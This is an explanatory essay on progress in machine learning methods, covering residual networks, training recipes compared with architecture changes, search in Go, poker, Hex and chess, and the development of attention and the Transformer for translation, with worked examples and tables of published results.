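After 2012, researchers improved on AlexNet largely by adding layers, and by 2015 the leading networks had 16 to 30. But in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014), Kaiming He and Jian Sun reported that accuracy stopped improving and could even fall when a network became too deep. This happened even when they added layers without making them narrower, so that the deeper network used more computation.

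*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one had a higher error on its own training images, so overfitting does not explain why it did worse. In principle, the deeper network should never do worse, because it could copy the 18 layers of the smaller network and have its other 16 layers pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution, or anything as good. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem.

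Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output. A block is a group of two or three layers that computes some function F(x) of its input x. In a plain network the block's output is F(x), whereas in a residual network, or ResNet, it is

y = F(x) + x

If a block should leave its input unchanged, a plain block has to learn weights that reproduce the input exactly, while a residual block only needs to move its weights towards zero, so that F(x) = 0 and y = x. More generally, each residual block can learn a small correction to its input. The layers in trained ResNets produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, as this explanation predicts.

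The added x also helps the error signal during backpropagation. For a block whose input is a single number, the slope of y with respect to x is F′(x) + 1 instead of F′(x). If F′(x) is 0.1 in every block, ten plain blocks shrink the signal by a factor of ten billion, while ten residual blocks multiply it by about 2.6. He and colleagues thought such shrinking, known as the vanishing gradient problem, was unlikely to be why their own deep plain networks trained poorly, although many accounts present residual connections as a cure for it. Those networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and the researchers checked that the error signals stayed at a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the reason for later work.

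Their main comparison is one of the cleanest tests of an architectural change. The plain and residual networks had the same depth, width and number of weights, and apart from some additions, they did the same arithmetic:

| Depth | Plain network, top-1 error | Residual network, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections sped up the training of an 18-layer network but barely changed its final error. In a 34-layer network, they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points. On smaller images, a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%, while a 110-layer ResNet reached 6.43%.

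Most of the ResNet's saving in computation over VGG-16, a leading plain network from 2014, came from changes other than residual connections, such as narrower layers and batch normalization. VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 28.07% and needed 15.3 billion operations per image. The plain 34-layer network came within half a point of that error with 3.6 billion operations. Residual connections then improved accuracy without adding computation.

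ResNets also kept improving with depth, reaching a top-1 error of 21.43% at 152 layers. The averaged predictions of six ResNets won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. A 1,202-layer version, trained on the smaller images, fitted its training set almost perfectly but did worse on new images than the 110-layer one. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, so that network was limited by the amount of data and no longer by the difficulty of training.

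### Old networks with new recipes

Over the next five years, researchers published many new architectures, and often compared them with the ResNet's published scores from 2015. Training recipes had improved in the meantime, so these comparisons gave the newer networks an advantage that had nothing to do with their structure. Three groups tested how large that advantage was by retraining ResNets: Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*; Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*; and Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. Their results are in top-1 accuracy, which is 100% minus top-1 error:

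| Study | Network | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe and changes to the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 81.4% |

Bello and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of their 4.4-point accuracy gain to training methods and the rest to two small architectural changes. This split is reasonable for the total gain, but the credit each step gets depends on the order in which the steps were added. Training for 350 passes through the images instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted until they added more regularization. Adding dropout lowered it by 0.3 points. Then reducing weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, raised it by 1.5 points. Reducing weight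 decay appears to be the most valuable step partly because the network had too much regularization by then.

Part of the gain also came from compute, since the 350 passes used nearly four times as much as the original 90. Experiments by Wightman and colleagues are more informative because they included both a long recipe and a short one. The long recipe made 600 passes and reached 80.4%. The short one made 100 passes over smaller images, used a little over half the original training compute, and still reached 78.1%. Thus, 2.0 points of their 4.3-point gain required no extra compute. The other 2.3 points came from a recipe that made almost seven times as many passes as the original.

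"ResNet strikes back" also reports training the same network 100 times with different random starts. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to just under 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Gains of several points are therefore real, but a published improvement of 0.2 points from a single run may be luck.

The newer recipe removed much of the apparent advantage of some later designs. In the original results, EfficientNet-B2, published in 2019, scored 80.1% and ResNet-50 scored 76.1%. Under the 600-pass recipe, both reached 80.4%. EfficientNet-B2 still used only a quarter of the arithmetic per image, but it was slower on the GPU that Wightman and colleagues tested, processing about 1,790 images a second compared with about 2,540 for ResNet-50, because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic more efficiently than others.

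### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

From 2020, vision transformers began to replace convolutional networks at the top of the rankings. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. Many researchers attributed the improvement to attention, but the new networks also came with new training recipes.

Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about the same number of weights. They put considerable effort into finding a good 300-pass recipe for each network, and then trained both networks with both recipes:

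| | Recipe for ResNet-50 | Recipe for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network outperforms the other when both are trained with its recipe, so using the same recipe for both does not make a comparison fair. When each network uses its own recipe, the transformer, DeiT-S, leads by 0.5 points. On a separate set of newer test photographs, DeiT-S was ahead with either recipe, although one of those leads was only 0.2 points. These results suggest that the transformer has a small advantage at this size, much smaller than the effect of retraining ResNet-50.

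Liu and colleagues approached the question by changing a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. They never added attention itself. The newer recipe raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and changes to the structure added another 2.6, which took the network slightly past the Swin Transformer of similar size. The most useful changes were:

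- processing each channel of the image features separately while making the layers wider, which added 1.0 point but also increased the computation at that stage
- letting each convolution cover a 7-by-7 area instead of 3-by-3, which added 0.7 points
- using fewer unit functions in each block, which also added 0.7 points

Architecture thus accounts for about half of the gain in this experiment, compared with a quarter in the one by Bello and colleagues. The difference depends partly on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues used a recipe designed for transformers, which took ResNet-50 to 78.8% in 300 passes. Wightman and colleagues designed one for ResNet-50, which reached 79.8% in the same number of passes. From that higher starting point, the structural changes would add only 1.6 points, although the redesigned network might also have improved with its own recipe. Either way, a convolutional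 network could match the transformer without attention.

These experiments used only ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, and a common view was that transformers would outperform convolutional networks if both had far more data. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested this with NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021. Smith and colleagues trained the NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table compares their largest network with published results for transformers. Computing time is in hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google chip. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' times.

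| Network | Type | Core-hours of training before fine-tuning | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so more data and compute made a much larger difference than the choice between convolution and attention. The comparison is inexact because the transformers had trained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and the NFNets were optimized for the TPU-v4 and ran less efficiently on other chips. ImageNet accuracy is also only one test, and Smith and colleagues note that transformers may have practical advantages, such as handling images and text with similar components.

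"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" concludes that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complicated functions and through which gradients pass stably. NFNets and vision transformers both have residual connections and meet this condition, while a very deep network without them would not. The result therefore compares two good architectures, and is not evidence that earlier improvements in architecture were unimportant.

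### Estimates of efficiency gains in vision

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated the total effect of better methods by tracking how much compute it took to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy. This amount fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of training such a network by a factor of about 480.

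The factor of 44 is a compute-equivalent gain at one fixed, fairly low level of accuracy. It may understate the value of changes that mainly help larger networks, such as residual connections. It combines all improvements in architecture and training recipe, so it does not show how much each contributed.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and divided the improvement among compute, data and algorithms. They handled overlapping gains with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have been added. In Karpathy's retrained digit reader, for example, the modern recipe cut the error by 2.50 points by itself but by only 1.49 after the larger training set was in place, so its Shapley value is the average, about 2.0 points. The same calculation gives about 0.8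 points for the data, and the two values add up to the full improvement of 2.84 points.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as growth in compute to progress in image recognition. Most of the algorithmic gain came from more efficient use of compute rather than of data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would reduce the compute needed about 650-fold, while halving every 25 months would reduce it only about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies within this range. Both estimates indicate that algorithmic progress in vision was substantial, but its speed is much less certain.

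## Search in Go and poker, 2016 to 2024

Residual networks soon proved useful in the board game Go too. The methods that worked in chess had not worked well in Go. Its board has 361 points, so a program has far more moves to consider, and nobody had written a good formula for evaluating a position. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It evaluated positions with neural networks and used the evaluations to guide a search.

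AlphaGo Zero is a better case than its predecessor, AlphaGo, for comparing architecture changes with process improvements. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much playing strength increased when they added search to a trained network, and how much it increased with two changes to the network's structure.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

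AlphaGo had two main networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves deserved attention, and the value network estimated which side would win. AlphaGo Zero had one network with both outputs.

Unlike alpha-beta search, Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth. It spends most of its time on moves that look promising, so its tree grows unevenly. "Monte Carlo" refers to the quick, partly random games that earlier programs played from a position to the end in order to judge it. AlphaGo Zero dropped those games and judged positions with its network alone.

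For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and Q, the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Suppose that c is 1 and that a position has three legal moves with 16 visits between them:

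| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation then has three steps:

1. **Select.** The program follows B. It applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, then to its own next moves, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network gives probabilities for the moves available there and a value, which in this case is −0.7 for the program.
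3. **Back up.** It includes this value in the average of every move along the path. B's average falls from 0.20 to (5 × 0.20 − 0.7)/6 = 0.05.

B's sum is now only 0.23, so the next simulation tries A. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. When playing for strength, it chose the move with the most visits, because a high average over a few visits may be a fluke.

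### The gains from search and from architecture

Silver and colleagues rated several versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds per move. One entrant was AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Search | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | not given | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
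| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, a close relative of Zero that also learned from human games | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody could play enough games to check it. The formula is more reliable over smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match played at a slower pace.

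Even without search, the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 GPUs. At that gap, the network should win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan. It should win only about 2% against AlphaGo Lee.

To measure the effect of architecture, the researchers trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Two used the plain convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee and two used residual layers. Within each pair, one design had separate networks for policy and value and the other had a joint network. Each played with AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move. Residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and joining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins 97% of games, and one with a 1,200-point lead wins 99.9%.

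The first gain isn't due to residual connections alone, because the residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in their main part compared with 12. Experiments on ImageNet suggest that the extra depth would have helped little without the connections. The deeper networks had no extra time to play, but they used more arithmetic in training. Part of the second gain came from speed, since running one network takes less computation than running two. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that learning both tasks together led the network to learn features useful for both. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but played much better.

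The 2,130-point gain from search and the 1,200-point gain from architecture cannot be compared directly because they come from different tests. The search gain was measured on a 40-block network after 40 days of training, and the architecture gain on smaller networks that were already playing with search. Separating the two contributions would require ratings for all four designs with and without search. The search would also have had little to guide it without good networks.

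Larger networks might also have improved results in Go. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted curves to small networks that played Connect Four and Pentago. If the same curves held for Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached a higher rating for the same training compute. This is speculative because Go is a much bigger game. A larger network would also have made each simulation slower.

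### Training on the results of search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and used no human games. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself and searches before every move.
2. For each position, it records the share of visits that each move received, π, and who eventually won the game, z.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its probabilities p move towards π and its value v moves towards z.
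4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over the self-play.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose that, after 1,600 simulations in the example above, 25% of the visits went to A, 70% to B and 5% to C. The network had originally given these moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and training would raise its probability for B towards 70%. The next search from that position would start out favouring B, and could spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. The search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it, so its choices remain useful targets as the network improves.

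Training on moves chosen by search thus put the gain from a process improvement into the network's weights. The network that reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without looking ahead had learned from millions of games in which every move came from a search. Search also used most of the computation. The first training run, which lasted three days, produced 4.9 million games. At roughly 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations, which took several hundred times as much arithmetic as the weight updates. AlphaZero, the version that also learned chess and shogi, similarly used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

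AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop can also count as an advance in data. The same researchers trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did (54% compared with 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Since both had the same architecture, the difference came from their training data, which AlphaGo Zero had generated by searching.

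### Poker and hidden information

Search is harder in poker because a player can't see the opponent's cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a small game. Ann flips a coin and looks at it. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents on average for heads and costs her 50 cents for tails. Or she can let Bob guess how it landed, losing a dollar if he is right and winning a dollar if he is wrong. Bob should guess heads 25% of the time. Ann then gains an average of 50 cents with heads and loses an average of 50 cents with tails, the same as if she sold the coin, so she can't profit from her secret.

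If the sale prices for heads and tails were swapped, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be the same. His best strategy depends on an option Ann has already turned down. Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't search forward from the current position and ignore how the game got there.

Poker programs before Libratus did most of their computation in advance. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programmers grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes and solved the smaller game. They called the result a blueprint. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, also searched during play, repeatedly solving a more detailed version of the rest of the hand. To ensure that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint, the calculation can give the opponent an imaginary option to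 leave and collect whatever she could have won against the blueprint.

In 2015, the same laboratory's Claudico lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). In 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. Search can't account for all of the improvement, because Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* also describes new algorithms for the blueprint and for a third component that filled gaps in it over time.

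Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that its blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing. Pluribus played on two ordinary processors, relying on the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds and searching in real time after that. It looked only a few moves ahead, and it couldn't give each position where the search stopped a single value, as a chess program does, because a position's value depends on how the players continue. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that Pluribus instead let each simulated player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint itself, or one of three versions that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Carnegie Mellon University called this search the main breakthrough behind the program.

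A smaller program gives a better idea of how much computing power such search can replace. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes a poker program that beat two earlier top programs using a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory. According to the paper, a program this strong would previously have needed a supercomputer.

Noam Brown, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, has made the much stronger claim in talks that about 20 seconds of search in a hand of poker helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. The notes to Latent Space's interview with him, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of inference compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size, without defining the unit. Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), base the poker comparison on results from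 a medium-sized poker game in the 2017 paper on subgame solving.

In that setting, a larger model means a more detailed blueprint. If more detail has almost stopped helping, any other improvement will be equivalent to an enormous increase in size. The claim may well be right for that game and that kind of blueprint, but it is not a general measure of how much model size search can replace.

### An exchange rate from Hex

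In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how playing strength in Hex increased with training compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Between the levels of random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

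On the 9-by-9 board, he then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search compute. This trade-off held down to the minimum search of one position per move.

This rate is nearly even when measured in multiples, but training uses far more compute than searching for one move. A player trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP that searches 32 positions per move should be about as strong as one trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP that searches 480. The second player uses 9 × 10¹⁶ fewer FLOP in training. Jones found that a network using about 500,000 FLOP per position was enough for perfect play on this board. With that network, the second player's extra search takes about 2.2 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, so it would have to make around 400 million moves before the extra search used more compute than the training it replaced.

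The rate surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all the positions that might arise.

At the Hex rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute, matching the 2,130 points that search added in Go would take about 18,000 times as much compute. Go may not follow that rate, so this is only a rough indication that factors in the thousands are possible. Jones also looked for sudden improvements in Hex that might mark a key insight about the game, and found none. Strength rose smoothly with compute, although he cautioned that this might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

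### Chess without search

Strong chess play does not require search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without looking ahead. Their largest model, a Transformer with 270 million weights, predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this result, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

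The training data, however, came from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search. Stockfish evaluated 15.3 billion pairs of positions and moves, searching for 50 milliseconds on each, which amounts to about 24 years of computing on one processor. The search had moved from play to training, as in AlphaGo Zero's loop. The program also uses Stockfish during play when it rates each of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win, because otherwise it sometimes switches between winning plans and fails to win.

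Its rating against other programs on Lichess was much lower, at 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
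|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The 270-million-weight Transformer | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, as used to produce the training data | not tested | 2,711 |

The scores without search for AlphaZero and Leela are for their value networks, which performed better than their policy networks. A modest search of 400 simulations added 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, enough to score about 93% against the network alone. The Transformer remained 412 points behind the engine used to train it. Increasing the model's size from 9 million weights to 270 million had gained only 274 points, and Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether more scale would close the gap or whether that would require a new architecture.

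There is some evidence that architecture matters. Ruoss and colleagues report that the Leela team's newer chess-adapted Transformers outperformed their own models of similar size with less computation. But the best programs continued to search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17, which combined alpha-beta search with a small neural network, as the strongest chess engine of its time. Search during play is unnecessary for grandmaster-level chess, but it still gave the strongest programs an advantage.

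### Why games suit search

AlphaGo Zero needed little knowledge of Go beyond an exact statement of the rules. Its programmers supplied the legal moves in every position, the result of each move, and a rule for scoring a finished game. The program could therefore simulate any move exactly, as in chess, and the final scores gave training an unambiguous target. Human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the program trained with simpler rules that always produce a score.

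MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, matched AlphaZero without having the rules to search with. Instead, it learned its own model of how a game responds to moves. It still had real games to learn from, each with a definite result. For most tasks outside games, such as writing an essay or planning a project, the effects of a step and the quality of the outcome are harder to compute. In Imbue's 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown described the search methods for poker and Go as "always relatively domain specific", and said that a truly general way to use more compute at inference could unlock a lot of potential.

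## Attention and the Transformer, from 2014

While search was producing the advances in Go and poker, progress in language came mainly from new network designs. Much of the early work was on machine translation, which has plenty of training examples and a convenient measure called BLEU. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100, mostly by counting the short runs of words it shares with a human translation.

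### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

In 2014, most networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, which it updates after each word:

h_t = F(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the current word in numerical form, and F uses the same weights at every step. The state has to carry everything about the earlier words that the network will need later. During training, the error signal travels back through the same steps, so a 50-word sentence causes the same vanishing gradients as a 50-layer network.

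Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces this problem by adding a memory cell. In the usual version, the cell's contents c change as follows:

c_t = k · c_{t−1} + a · g

Here g is the new information, and the gates k and a are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much of g to add. The network recomputes both gates at each word. If k stays at 0.99, about 60% of the error signal survives 50 steps. The addition helps for much the same reason as it does in a residual network.

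*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM to read an English sentence and a second to write the French translation from the first one's final state. That state always had 8,000 numbers, regardless of the sentence's length. A single pair of LSTMs scored 30.6 BLEU and five pairs together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system that assembled translations from stored phrases.

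Reversing the order of the English input words had raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues thought this helped because it put the first English words next to the first French ones. Distance between related words was evidently a serious obstacle, even for an LSTM. The network was also slow because it had to finish each word before starting the next. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs.

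### Attention as a repair for translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing every sentence into one fixed-size vector was a bottleneck. Their network kept a separate vector for each source word instead. To write each word of the translation, it followed three steps:

1. A small network scores how well each source position matches the current state of the part that is writing.
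2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. The network averages the source vectors using these weights, and uses the result to choose the next word.

Every step is a smooth calculation, so backpropagation can train the scoring along with the rest of the network, and nobody has to label which words correspond. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the network put most weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then shifted the weight back one word at a time for the rest of the phrase.

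Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same data for about five days each:

| Longest sentence in training | BLEU without attention | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |

The network without attention did much worse as sentences got longer. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no such decline, even on test sentences of more than 50 words. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because the attention network also processed the source sentence in both directions and so had more hidden units.

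The LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues also translated long sentences well, without attention. A single network scored 30.6, higher than the 28.5 that Bahdanau and colleagues reached with longer training. The LSTM was large, with 384 million weights, and had a bigger vocabulary. Attention was therefore a good way to translate long sentences, but a large fixed state and a reversed input could also work.

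### Self-attention on three tokens

Bahdanau's attention connects the translation to the source. Self-attention connects the tokens of a single text to one another. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned sets of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives. For a whole text at once, the formula is

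Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Suppose that a text begins "Mary says she", that d is 4, and that the network has produced these vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| says | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

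The calculation for "she" is:

1. Multiply its query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives 4 for "Mary", 0 for "says" and 2 for "she" itself.
2. Divide by √4 = 2, which gives 2, 0 and 1.
3. Apply softmax. The powers of e are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.
4. Average the values with these weights: 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33).

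The new vector for "she" now contains information about "Mary", which may help later layers work out whom the pronoun refers to. The same steps give the results for the other tokens:

| Token | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "says" | Weight on "she" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | masked | masked | (1, 0) |
| says | 0.88 | 0.12 | masked | (0.88, 0.12) |
| she | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (0.91, 0.33) |

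A language model masks later tokens because its predictions could otherwise draw on the very words it is trained to predict. Dividing the dot products by √d matters more when vectors have more dimensions, because their dot products tend to be larger. Without this scaling, softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token, which would bring its gradient close to zero and stall training.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation network built from such layers, with no recurrence or convolution. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Residual connections surround both parts, and a normalization step keeps the numbers at a reasonable size. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the Transformer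 also adds a position signal to each token's vector.

### Translation scores and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues compared the Transformer with earlier systems for translating English into German and French, mainly Google's recurrent GNMT and the convolutional ConvS2S. Both already used attention between the source and the translation.

| System | German BLEU | German training FLOP | French BLEU | French training FLOP |
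|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several GNMT networks combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big size | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

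On English-to-German translation, the base Transformer beat the GNMT ensemble with about 1/55 of the training compute. On English-to-French, the base version scored below every rival in the table, while the big version scored above them all. The compute figures are estimates based on training time, the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. The big version's French score is also uncertain, because the paper's table gives 41.8 and its text gives 41.0.

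### Direct access and parallel training

One of the Transformer's two advantages over recurrent networks is direct access to earlier tokens. In a recurrent network, information from the first of 100 words passes through 99 updates before it reaches the last, and each update can degrade it. A self-attention layer connects the two words in one step. A convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant words, because each layer covers only a short stretch of text.

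The other advantage is parallel training. In the example above, the calculation for "she" does not depend on the results for "Mary" or "says", so a GPU can compute all three rows at once. A recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next. The Transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens with vectors of length d, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², a ratio of n/d. With vectors of length 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about 200 times as many for a document of 100,000 tokens. When generating text, a Transformer also has to store the keys and values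 of all the earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested how much of the Transformer's success came from its architecture. They rebuilt GNMT's LSTM network with techniques that had appeared in newer systems, including multiple attention heads, layer normalization and a better training recipe, and called the result RNMT+. They then trained it and the big Transformer on the same data:

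| | RNMT+ | Transformer, big size |
|---|---|---|
| French BLEU | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| German BLEU | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| Weights | 379 million | 375 million |
| Operations per sentence pair, forward pass | 28.1 billion | 31.2 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second on each GPU | 30 | 50 |
| GPU-hours of training for French | 3,840 | 1,920 |

RNMT+, an LSTM network, translated slightly better than the Transformer and scored 2.1 BLEU points higher than GNMT on French. Most of the improvement in translation quality since GNMT therefore did not depend on removing recurrence. But RNMT+ needed twice as much GPU time as the Transformer, even though it used fewer operations per sentence. The Transformer carried out nearly twice as many operations per second on each GPU because more of its work could run in parallel.

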